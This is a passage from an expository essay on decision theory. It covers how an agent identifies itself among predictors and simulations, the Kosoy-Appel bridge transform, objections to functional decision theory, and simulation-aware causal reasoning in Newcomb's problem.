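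A model probably also has to reproduce more of a writer's reasoning when she writes more of it down. Suppose she writes out each step of the Collatz process, starting from a number that is new to the model. To predict each number, the model has to halve the previous one or triple it and add one, or do something equivalent. If it keeps getting them right, it goes through her written calculation step by step, though it may do the arithmetic within each step quite differently. But if she does the calculation in her head and writes only "two boxes", the model might get the answer right by using a shortcut or guessing.

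## How would an agent recognize itself in a world that contains its predictors?

An outside observer can compare an agent with its predictor by examining both. An agent that learns about the world from its own observations must first work out which part of the world it is. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this *naturalized induction*, the problem of fitting a model of oneself into one's model of the world.

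*Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) contrasts naturalized reasoners with "Cartesian" ones, which assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment. The standard Cartesian example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. It predicts a stream of data without having to determine where in the world the stream arrives.

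### Two machines in one world model

Suppose a robot has learned an accurate physical model of a laboratory that contains two computers. One is inside the robot and receives images from its camera. The other belongs to a predictor and runs a model of the robot on artificial images. The robot has just seen a red light, and both computers have just received an image of one.

The physical model gives the voltages in both computers but does not include percepts. To use the model, the robot needs a *bridge hypothesis*, a claim about which physical events correspond to its own percepts and acts. This hypothesis could link the robot's percepts to the first computer only, or to both.

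This affects what the robot should expect. Suppose the first computer is about to receive a green image and the second a blue one. If only the first computer counts, the robot should expect to see green. If both count, it should be unsure, even though it knows every physical fact about the laboratory. How unsure depends on how an agent should reason about the number of its copies, which MIRI lists as a separate problem.

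It also affects what the robot should do. *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a problem called One Button Per Agent, in which two similar agents with the same goals each have a button. If the first agent presses, both gain 1 unit of value, and if the second presses, both lose 50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you. If the second is not, CDT recommends pressing. If the second is also an instance of you, you could be either agent, and with even odds CDT values pressing at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50, or −24.5. Oesterheld notes that this is essentially Newcomb's problem, with pressing in place of two-boxing and the second agent in place of the simulation.

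EDT recommends not pressing in either case, provided that the two agents' choices are strongly correlated. But its recommendation depends on the bridge hypothesis in a variant called One Button Per World, where the two agents live in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the agent in the second world is not an instance of you, you can infer from your own experience that the second world isn't real, so pressing is safe. If it is an instance of you, the second world may be the real one, and both theories recommend not pressing.

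Bridge hypotheses can also be hard to learn. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, point out that specifying how a stream of observations connects to a robot's computer takes about as much information as connecting it to a clump of dust in outer space. A Cartesian learner that prefers simple hypotheses therefore initially treats the two as about equally plausible. It also too readily believes that simple changes in its observations affect how the world works. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. "Everything works differently once all the pixels are black" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels, but it would be an extremely complicated exception to the laws of physics.

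### Matching inputs and outputs

The simplest criterion identifies the agent by matching inputs and outputs, and ignores what happens inside a machine. Oesterheld proposed a criterion of this kind in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (2017). In its plainest form, anything in the world model that responds to every input as the agent would is an instance of the agent.

One attraction of this approach is that we can test it. Oesterheld suspects that claims about which algorithm a physical process implements can't be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them. A commenter objected that whether any agents exist would then not be an objective matter, so no decision theory could be objectively correct. Oesterheld agreed that the problem implies some relativism, and suggested that decision theories may be like goals or prior probabilities,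 which also lack any further justification.

The look-up predictor is the hard case for the behaviorist. If its table covers every number that the Collatz agent could receive, the table matches the agent's behavior perfectly, so for the behaviorist it counts as an instance of the agent. Counting a table as an instance causes few problems when the agent has to choose. Suppose that the second agent in the button problem is a table of the robot's past choices, and that the robot always chooses the same way in the same situation. The table then presses if and only if the robot does, so the robot should take it into account. The behaviorist's view is much harder to accept when the robot has to form expectations, because the robot would have to consider that it might be the table, and that what it sees next might depend on which row someone looks up next.

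Oesterheld makes a similar objection to the idea that a process implements a program to the extent that their outputs correlate. Merge sort and insertion sort give the same output for every list, but in his view they have very different "subjective experiences". It is also unclear how much a process should count if it matches the agent only some of the time. One could require a perfect correlation, as he mentions, but a machine that always gives the opposite answer is also perfectly correlated with the agent. So the behaviorist also needs a rule for which physical events count as which answers, and too much freedom in choosing that rule would cause the same problem as the read-out maps that let the clock simulate everything.

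### Matching internal steps

A structural criterion requires a predictor's internal steps to match the robot's, which excludes the table. Under this criterion, the robot would look for machines that simulate it in Krumm and Müller's sense.

This criterion has trouble with programs rewritten without changing what they compute. Suppose the Collatz agent identifies itself by its source code, in which tripling and halving are separate steps. A compiler translates the code into instructions for the hardware, and compilers often combine steps to save time. If this one merges steps as the coarse predictor does, the hardware will skip some of the agent's states. Under the strict version of the criterion, the agent would then fail to recognize itself in its own hardware. It could instead identify itself by the instructions its hardware carries out, but then an update that only made it faster would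 seem to remove it from the world.

A looser version might disregard small changes to a program, such as storing the answer for the number 1 instead of calculating it. Storing the answer for 2 is another small change, but after a thousand such changes, the program looks up the answer for every number up to 1,000 in a table. Blass and colleagues described the same difficulty for algorithms in general, where it might be harmless to leave the boundary vague. The robot can't leave it vague so easily, because it needs to know whether to expect green or be unsure.

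### Whether the physical facts depend on the output

Kosoy and Appel's theory takes a different approach. Roughly, it asks whether the physical facts depend on what the agent's program outputs.

A *computational universe* assigns a possible output to every program under consideration. In one such universe the Collatz agent takes two boxes on input 27, and in another it takes one. Only the first is correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know that. A *hypothesis* is a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state of the world. For example, one hypothesis might be that a predictor's screen shows whatever the agent's program outputs on 27.

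The *bridge transform* takes a hypothesis and determines which facts about programs are *manifest* in the physical world. It pairs each physical state with a set α of computational universes that the physical facts do not rule out. If we replace the actual computational universe with any other in α and keep the physical state the same, the result must still fit the hypothesis. A program's output is manifest if it is the same in every universe in α, which is roughly what it means here for the world to run the program.

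Suppose the screen shows "two boxes". If α contained a universe in which the agent takes one box, we could switch to it, and the screen would disagree with the program. The hypothesis rules out that disagreement, so the agent takes two boxes in every universe in α, and its act is manifest. If the screen showed "two boxes" whatever the program did, the switch would cause no contradiction and the act would not have to be manifest.

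In symbols, Γ is the set of computational universes, 2^Γ is the set of all its subsets, and Φ is the set of physical states. A *contribution* is like a probability distribution, but its total may be less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on Γ × Φ. Its bridge transform Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions θ on Γ × 2^Γ × Φ that meet two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) is greater than 0 only if y ∈ α.
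2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where θₛ(y′, x) is the sum of θ(y, α, x) over all y and α for which s(y) = y′ and y′ ∈ α.

The function s makes the switches, and the requirement that y′ ∈ α discards any switch to a universe outside α.

Θ is a set of contributions rather than one probability distribution because the theory requires *Knightian uncertainty*, in which an agent does not settle on a single probability. Kosoy explains in a comment that with ordinary probabilities, more or less every program would always be running. For example, suppose an agent gives each of its two acts probability exactly 1/2, and the physical world is the same either way. If α contained both acts, we could switch every case to "one box", which would give that act probability 1. The belief allows only 1/2, so α can't contain both acts, and the act is manifest even though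 nothing physical depends on it.

Dependence can also be partial. Kosoy and Appel consider a program with two possible outputs and an agent that is totally uncertain about which one it produces. They prove that the probability of the output not being manifest is at most 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the probability distributions over physical outcomes that would follow from each output. This distance is 0 if the output makes no difference to the probabilities of those outcomes, and 1 if the two outputs never lead to the same outcome.

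In Neal's example, a predictor has a careless assistant. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code perfectly, but the assistant fills the box wrongly 30% of the time. The box is then full with probability 0.7 if the program outputs "one box" and 0.3 if it outputs "two boxes", so d is 0.4. If the hypothesis describes only the box, the probability that the output is not manifest may be as high as 0.6, even though the machine ran the whole program. If the hypothesis also describes the machine's memory, d is 1 and the output is certainly manifest.

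In general, a more detailed description can reveal more running programs but never rule out any already found, so the theory can show that a program is running but never that it isn't.

### Verdicts on the five predictors

The bridge transform covers the whole universe, so the Collatz agent's own run on 27 would make its act manifest even without a predictor. To isolate what the predictor adds, suppose someone cancels the game after the prediction, so the agent never receives the number.

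Neither Oesterheld nor Kosoy and Appel discuss the Collatz agent, so the verdicts below are inferences from their criteria and from Krumm and Müller's test. In the last column, "no" means only that the act doesn't have to be manifest.

| Predictor | Same inputs and outputs? | Same internal steps? | Do the physical facts depend on the agent's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
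| Look-up | Yes, if the table covers every possible input | No | Yes, through the past run recorded in the table |
| Class frequencies | No | No | No, unless the records include this number |
| Merged steps | Yes | Not under the strict test | Yes, if the hypothesis includes the fact that merging preserves the count |
| Proof | Yes, if it can search long enough proofs | Only if it works through the run line by line | Yes, if the hypothesis links what the search finds to the agent's act |

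The look-up table counts as the agent under both the behaviorist criterion and the dependence criterion, but for different reasons. If someone had filled in the table by tossing coins and happened to get every row right, it would still meet the behaviorist criterion, because its outputs would match the agent's. It would fail the dependence criterion, because the coins would have landed the same way whatever the program's output.

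The class-frequency predictor fails the behaviorist's test. It gives the same answer for 11 and 27 because they have the same remainder when divided by 16, but the agent takes one box on 11 and two on 27, so the predictor must be wrong about one of them. If its records do not include 27, its prediction for 27 depends only on what the agent did with other numbers. The agent's act on 27 could then have been different without any physical difference, unless the hypothesis itself connects the acts on different numbers.

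Kosoy and Appel's criterion determines whether a program's output is manifest somewhere in the universe, but not where or how many times, which the robot also needs to know. Kosoy explains that when an agent sees a red room, for example, the agent's location makes no difference. In the laboratory, the two computers carry out the same computation as long as they receive the same images. Once one receives green and the other blue, there are two histories, which Kosoy and Appel treat as two copies. But they do not give the robot a probability of seeing green. They suggest that the theory might need a "theory of epiphenomena" to predict which copy's experiences will be one's own.

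### An agent that already knows the proof

The proof-based predictor is the hard case for the dependence criterion. Suppose the Collatz agent is about to receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and hasn't noticed the two-line proof that it will take one box, but believes the predictor will find a proof of whatever it will do. The announcement then depends on the program's output, so the act is manifest, even though no machine has done any of the thousand halvings.

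Now suppose the agent has noticed the proof. Its hypothesis then includes only computational universes in which it takes one box on 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Kosoy and Appel point out that anything a hypothesis takes as a fact is automatically manifest. The predictor is therefore irrelevant, because the act would be manifest even in a universe that contained only a rock. Kosoy accepts this consequence for simple sums, and thinks the universe is always running 2 + 2. The consequence is harder to accept for an agent looking for itself, because the agent would find more and more of its own computations running everywhere as it learned more mathematics.

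The predictor that merges steps raises a related problem, because its announcement depends directly on the output of a different program from the agent's. The announcement also depends on the agent's program if and only if the hypothesis includes the fact that the two programs always agree. An agent could therefore fail to recognize itself in the predictor until it works out, with a few lines of algebra, that they do.

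Kosoy and Appel ask whether manifest facts can be objective if they depend on what an agent knows. They tentatively answer that the agent is physical, so any fact it has learned is manifest in its own state. A second agent that knew the first was rational would have to agree. This may let agents agree about what is manifest, but it doesn't distinguish a predictor that performs a thousand halvings from one that performs none.

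### Can more copies ever be worse?

Kosoy is more worried about what the theory implies for an agent's preferences. A physicalist agent prepares for the worst case that its hypotheses allow, and it can never rule out that more programs are running. If running another program would make things worse, the agent always has to assume that the program is running. It therefore chooses as if it had preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this requirement on preferences the monotonicity principle.

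For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst possible outcome and that an additional copy never leaves the agent worse off. In the version they work out in detail, only the best-off copy matters, so a predictor could run a second, miserable copy without harming the agent's interests. Most people think about their own futures very differently, and one commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death.

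Kosoy and Appel call the result odd and offer several responses. Perhaps people are not perfect physicalists, or nobody can be certain that death ends experience, so that a preference for death is really a hope about what follows. Perhaps we should accept the principle. Another option is to change the transform so that it assumes as few running programs as possible. This would remove the principle, but more detailed descriptions would no longer reliably add to what an agent knows, which Kosoy and Appel expect would interfere with learning. In a review about a year later, Kosoy had found no new problems with the theory, but wrote that every known solution to this problem still required accepting something philosophically strange.

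### Choosing without finding oneself

Oesterheld considers an agent that adds a fictional copy of itself to every world model and pretends to be certain that it is this copy. The copy, which he calls a logical zombie, has no physical effects. The agent then follows EDT, using the correlations between the copy's choice and the behavior of the real machines, without looking for itself among them. In One Button Per Agent, it doesn't press, because not pressing is evidence that neither agent presses, and it never has to decide whether the second agent is an instance of it.

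A commenter pointed out that updateless decision theory, in which an agent does not revise its view of which worlds are possible based on what it observes, already avoids the problem in this way. Oesterheld agreed, though he thinks his own version is easier to specify formally.

The disadvantage is that such an agent can't learn anything from its own existence. In One Button Per World it never presses, even if the second world obviously contains no instance of it. The method also doesn't work for CDT. A fictional copy has no effects, so CDT would be indifferent between all its options. A CDT agent must believe that it might be a machine before it can try to control what that machine does.

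A comment on Oesterheld's post credits Stuart Armstrong with the view that it shouldn't matter to an agent whether a predictor simulates it, in which case it might be the simulation, or predicts it some other way. For CDT it has to matter under any of the three criteria, because under each one some of the five predictors count as the agent and others don't.

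## Does a decision bear on a prediction only if both compute the same function?

Functional decision theory (FDT) comes close to the view credited to Armstrong. An agent that follows FDT asks what would be different if the function it computes had another output. The prediction may be different whether or not the predictor runs the agent, so the agent doesn't have to ask whether it is inside the predictor.

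### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. In their example, two calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Calculators built by humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would also agree, so the agreement doesn't require the shared history that most calculators on Earth have, or any effect of one calculator on the other.

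Correlation alone does not make a decision bear on a prediction. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the Tokyo one pink. Causal dependence does count, as a special case. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something different if the calculator had shown a different result.

The scribe fits the definition badly because she does no arithmetic. Newcomb's predictor doesn't quite fit it either, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as holding only an accurate representation of the agent's decision function. But both the scribe and the predictor would have behaved differently if the function had given a different output. On a strict reading of the definition, a decision bears on a prediction only if both compute the same function. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares use it requires only that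 the prediction would have been different if the function's output had been different.

### How an FDT agent chooses

An FDT agent has a model of the world in which one variable stands for the output of its own decision function. It evaluates its options like this:

1. Suppose that the function outputs a particular act.
2. Change everything in the model that depends on that output, and hold the rest fixed.
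3. Work out the expected value of the result.
4. Repeat this for every available act, and choose the act with the highest value.

In symbols, the agent chooses the act a that maximizes E[V | do(F = a)]. V is the value of the outcome, F represents the function's output, and "do" means setting a variable from outside instead of learning its value. CDT uses the same formula but sets the agent's physical act instead of F, so only the effects of that act change.

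Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, and let p be the probability that a CDT agent assigns to the box being full.

| Supposition | Chance that the box is full | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| FDT: the function outputs "one box" | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| FDT: the function outputs "two boxes" | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| CDT: the agent takes one box | p | p × $1,000,000 |
| CDT: the agent takes both boxes | p | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

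So the FDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes two. The predictor's occasional mistakes do not remove the dependence. A cosmic ray could occasionally make one calculator show the wrong sum, but its display would still be a good guide to what the other one shows.

EDT also favors one box here, and for the same amounts. It differs from FDT in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people love smoking and causes fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. FDT recommends smoking, because the function's output doesn't affect whether the lesion is present.

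### Dependence without a copy

The proof-based predictor leaves the box empty for any two-boxer and fills it for a one-boxer if its proof search goes far enough. If an FDT agent assigns probability s to the search going far enough, it expects s × $1,000,000 from taking one box and exactly $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one box if s is above 0.001. To decide, the agent doesn't need to consider whether the proof repeats the agent's own steps or whether the predictor is conscious.

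The same goes for the look-up predictor, whose table records the agent's acts as the scribe's notes record the calculator's sums.

A predictor can also run a copy of the agent without the box's contents depending on the copy's choice. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's code perfectly, but its assistant loses the result and tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. An instance of the agent has run, and perhaps wondered which boxes to take, but its choice had no effect on the contents, so FDT recommends taking both boxes.

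### Dependence that seems irrelevant

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a shared function connects an agent to far too much. His example is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would.

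The father matters only because he computed the same function as his son. He is not a predictor and knows nothing about his son's decision. One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to choose alike, since the first father would have had no reason to accept the misery. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that they probably choose alike. This seems to meet the objection, and an FDT agent would have to accept the recommendation or explain why the father faced a different problem.

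In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes a case in which the agent can see the result of the prediction. The agent chooses between two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100, and the left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. In a note, a long-dead predictor explains that it put the bomb there because its simulation of the agent took the right box. It would have put no bomb there if it had predicted "left", and it is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box because if the function's output were "left", the simulation would also have gone left and there would be no bomb.

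MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should take the better outcome. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied that the agent should be judged by the odds before the prediction, when a policy of going left was almost certain to save $100. He compared the complaint to that of a gambler who calls a very favorable bet irrational after losing it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate over such recommendations as an impasse. The two sides agree about what depends on the function but disagree about whether that dependence still matters once the agent has seen how things turned out.

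### Supposing that a sum comes out differently

A deterministic function has only one output for each input. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that this creates a difficulty, because the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b. This is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to say what would happen if a mathematical truth were false. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that reasoning, if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill adds that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the closest world in which a sum has a different answer may have no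 atoms, and therefore no money.

One could avoid this by holding only some of the mathematics fixed, but would then have to say which parts. The Collatz agent takes one box on both 28 and 29, and a predictor can infer its act on 29 from a record of its act on 28. If we suppose that the agent takes two boxes on 29 and hold its act on 28 fixed, the prediction stays the same, so it does not depend on the decision. If we instead hold fixed the algebra that links the two numbers, the act on 28 has to change, and so does the prediction. We cannot hold all the arithmetic fixed, because it settles that 29 takes 18 steps and therefore that the agent takes one box.

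Schwarz raises the same question about decision problems. If we suppose that FDT recommends something different in one problem, can we hold its recommendations in other problems fixed? If we can't, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. People reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They avoid the problem in their formal theory by giving the agent a graph of what depends on what, just as CDT agents start with a graph of causes. They acknowledge that there is a good account of how to discover causes from observation and experiment but none of how to discover subjunctive dependence, and they call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

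Demski describes two pieces of partial progress, though neither gives a general rule for what to hold fixed. The first is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. So far, he says, it has produced only something like EDT's conditional probabilities for logical facts. The second is a simplified decision theory that counts an act as possible if the agent cannot prove that it won't take that act, so a deterministic agent still has several options to compare.

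Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box". That supposition could have been true, and a predictor that examined such an agent would have predicted one box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that the agent would also have to imagine every predictor of its actual function behaving as if that function had changed, which brings back the original problem.

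Their reply is right about some cases but not all. If a predictor reads the agent's code, it would have read different code if the agent had been different, and no mathematics has to change. But suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone on the other side of the universe who happens to compute the same function. If the agent had been a different kind of agent, the distant player would have stayed the same. Schwarz's supposition therefore gives up this kind of dependence, along with the conclusion that the son should follow his father. Whether that is a loss depends on whether a shared function matters when nothing else connects two agents.

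Sjölander (2026) takes a similar approach in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, using structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and an independent random term. He adds one variable for the agent's picture of the world and another, D, for the decision theory it follows. He then judges a theory by how well a population would do if something like education or policy made everyone adopt it. Changing D is an ordinary causal intervention, so nobody has to imagine that a false sum is true. But changing D affects a prediction only if the model has a path from D to the predictor, and the person who writes the equations has to decide whether there is one.

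### Which function does a machine compute?

MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. The calculator computes the negative of the sum if people there use the sign for negative numbers, as we do, and the sum itself if they use it for positive numbers. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it "really" computes, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation. Whether an agent should take one box or two would then depend on how the simulation's symbols are interpreted.

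One commenter answered that the two calculators are isomorphic, so each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If a simulation prints "une boîte" where the agent would say "one box", we can match the two because that match is the one that matters for the problem. This seems a good answer for the output. Whatever symbol leads the predictor to fill the box is its symbol for one-boxing, and the agent can ignore what the symbol would mean to anyone else.

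It does not address MacAskill's other worry, which also arose with the clock machine, that there are too many ways to map physical states to computational ones. Some process in the US economy might match the agent's algorithm by chance. If the agent then supposed that its function had a different output, it would also have to imagine a different economy, and it might easily care more about that than about the boxes. A single decision is even easier to match, because the outcomes of any event with two possible outcomes can be labeled "one box" and "two boxes".

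Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence. He thinks others need such an account as much as FDT's proponents do, because anyone who believes that an organism suffers in virtue of the computations it carries out needs there to be a fact about which computations those are. This gives a reason to look for an account but doesn't provide one. More radically, he suggests that an agent's view of what depends on its decision may be subjective, like a Bayesian's prior probabilities. Kosoy and Appel's criterion is somewhat like this, since what counts as depending on a program's output varies with the agent's hypothesis. If dependence is subjective, MacAskill's objection would lose much of its force, but two agents who agreed on every physical fact could disagree about whether to take one box without either being mistaken.

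### Predictors that use a correlate

Many predictors don't compute anything like the agent's function. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that the predictor looks only at nationality. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking two boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. He says the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

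Several commenters replied that two-boxing is clearly right when the predictor looks only at nationality, since an English person cannot become Scottish by leaving $1,000 behind. Demski distinguished evidential Newcomb problems, where the choice is evidence about the box's contents, from functional ones, where the contents depend on the decision function's output. FDT was meant to recommend one-boxing only in functional problems.

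This is consistent, but it weakens one of the main arguments for FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to the fact that one-boxers get rich. With Neal's group-based predictor at R = 0.7, one-boxers get $700,000 on average and two-boxers $301,000. FDT recommends two-boxing there, so its followers join the poorer group. A defender of FDT can say that one-boxing wouldn't have made them richer, because it wouldn't have changed the prediction, but CDT's defenders say the same about the original problem. The amounts people win therefore can't show that FDT is right in both cases. That requires the account of dependence that is still missing.

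MacAskill then argues that there is no sharp line between a correlate and a prediction. Suppose that some physical condition, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and directly causes money to be in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone notices the condition in a person, realizes that the person will one-box, and puts the money in the box. FDT presumably recommends taking one box. In intermediate cases, the go-between only partly understands what they are doing. At some point between the two original cases, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

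Demski and another commenter, who worked at MIRI, answered that any theory of choice has such jumps. A traveler choosing between two hotels should switch at some point if one slowly raises its price. In CDT, a slight change in a coin's bias can change the advice if the coin determines which of two causal structures is in place.

However, the comparison with hotels works only if dependence can change gradually. When the traveler switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so a small mistake about the price does the traveler almost no harm. If dependence is all or nothing, an FDT agent loses $1,000 by one-boxing on one side of MacAskill's line and gains about $999,000 on the other.

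### Dependence by degrees

It can do so if the predictor sometimes uses one method and sometimes another. Suppose that with probability q it consults a model that faithfully gives the output of the agent's function. Otherwise, it uses a demographic rule, which predicts one-boxing for people like the agent with probability g. An FDT agent holds g fixed:

- One box is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × g × $1,000,000.
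- Two boxes are worth (1 − q) × g × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The terms with g cancel, so one-boxing gains q × $1,000,000 and loses $1,000. The agent takes one box when q exceeds 0.001. At q = 0.0011, one-boxing is better by $100, and at q = 0.0009 it is worse by $100. The recommended choice still switches abruptly at q = 0.001, but the difference in value passes smoothly through zero, as it does with the hotels.

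If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever it doesn't consult the model, its overall accuracy at q = 0.001 is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005. EDT starts to favor one box at that accuracy, so the two theories agree. They disagree when the demographic rule is informative. Suppose q is 0.0005 and the rule predicts 70% of people correctly. EDT strongly favors one box if participants don't know how their own group chooses. FDT recommends taking two boxes, because under FDT only the $500 that one-boxing gains through the model counts.

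A demographic rule might depend slightly on the agent's function. Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this helps to explain why they, and the agent, take two boxes. If the agent's reasoning had led to one box, theirs might have too. He notes that this may not be enough to change the prediction. If the predictor predicts what most Scots do, the change would matter only if the Scots were almost evenly divided. But if the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, a ten-point increase in that share adds $100,000 to the box's expected value, far more than the $1,000 in the other box.

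In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) grades the connection differently, without requiring a shared function. His predictor has all the agent's data and more, arrives at a probability ω that the agent will take one box, and fills the box with probability ω. The agent doesn't know ω, but expects it to be p on average. The probability that the box is full is then higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and the difference is the variance of ω divided by p(1 − p). One-boxing is better when this difference exceeds 0.001. If p is 0.5, one-boxing is better when the predictor's extra data move ω to 0.48 or 0.52, but not when they move it only to 0.49 or 0.51.

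This also avoids sudden jumps in value and the question of what a machine computes. But Hoang's calculation conditions on the act, as EDT does, so it treats a demographic rule and a simulation alike if they are equally informative. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes a similar scale in logic, running from functional dependence, where the values of some variables fix the value of another, to looser correlations. FDT needs a scale on which a perfectly reliable correlate could still score zero.

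The mixed predictor has such a scale, but only because we assumed that its model was faithful, meaning that it would have given a different answer if the function's output had been different. Accuracy isn't enough, since the demographic rule may be right about this agent too. A model that runs the agent's code fairly clearly meets this condition. It is much less clear that one of Park and colleagues' replicas does, because it works from an interview about someone's life, and she might have told the interviewer the same things even if she had been going to take two boxes instead of one.

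She might treat this as one more uncertainty and give the replica a 20% chance of being faithful. She would not need to be precise, because with these amounts any probability over 0.1% favors taking one box. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 10%, and she would have to estimate more carefully. But this assumes that there is a fact about whether the replica is faithful. If MacAskill is right that nothing settles which function a replica computes, it is unclear what her 20% would be the probability of.

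## Should an agent predicted by simulation suspect that it is the simulation?

CDT can also favor taking one box if the agent thinks she might be a simulation run by the predictor, because the choice made in the simulation causes the real box to be full or empty.

### The original and the copy

Aaronson argued in 2005 that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates a participant in enough detail to create a copy of her, the person deliberating in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. Pinching herself would not help, because the copy would do the same. Aaronson concludes that she should take one box, and that she can do so without believing that the future affects the past. He accepts the strange consequence that whenever she thinks about anything relevant to the boxes, she should be unsure whether the thoughts are hers or the predictor's.

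Neal (2006) gives the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He had written a paper about it about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected.

The argument may seem to rely on backward causation. When a student proposed it again in a forum post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a commenter objected that a theory in which choices affect earlier predictions is no longer CDT. The student replied by setting out the order of events:

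1. The predictor scans the participant, A, and starts a simulation of her, B.
2. B faces simulated boxes and chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real box according to B's choice.
4. A faces the real boxes and chooses.

B's choice affects the prediction and A's does not, so every effect comes after its cause. The case is unusual only because neither knows which one she is. Another comment compares this to knowing that you descend from a famous person without knowing whether you are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. You can still think about the effects of your actions without knowing which you are.

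Nozick strengthened the case for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, they will want you to take both. Neal replied in 2006 that the friend may not be there, because you may be in a simulation that doesn't include them. He added that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box. This seems right if the friend is as unsure as you are about whether the boxes are real.

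### Neal's calculation

Neal works out the argument in detail in his 2026 paper. He assumes that the participant thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that, either way, she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible.

| | She is real | She is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Effect of taking one box instead of two | The real participant gets $1,000 less | The real participant gets $1,000,000 more |

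If she is real, one-boxing costs $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. If she is simulated, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 whatever the real participant does. So CDT favors one-boxing by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500. The calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy, R.

EDT also favors one box, by R × $999,000, which is about twice CDT's figure when R is close to 1. Under EDT, the participant treats her choice as evidence that her counterpart chooses the same way, so she counts the benefit of both choices, whereas under CDT she counts only the effect of her own choice.

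One-boxing can be the better choice even if she is probably not the simulation. If s is the probability that she is simulated, one-boxing is better when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, which is true whenever s is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

Since the two theories agree here, we can't use this version of the problem to decide which is correct. But Neal thinks it undermines one argument for EDT. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong, and he holds that only a simulation could be so accurate. In that case, a follower of CDT takes one box too.

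### Three simulations and eight cents

A predictor that could not simulate people perfectly might run several simulations with random variations and go with the majority. Neal considers one that runs three. He supposes that the real participant and the three simulated ones all randomize, each taking one box with probability p. A majority of the simulations then takes one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant's expected payoff is

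u = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where u is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box.

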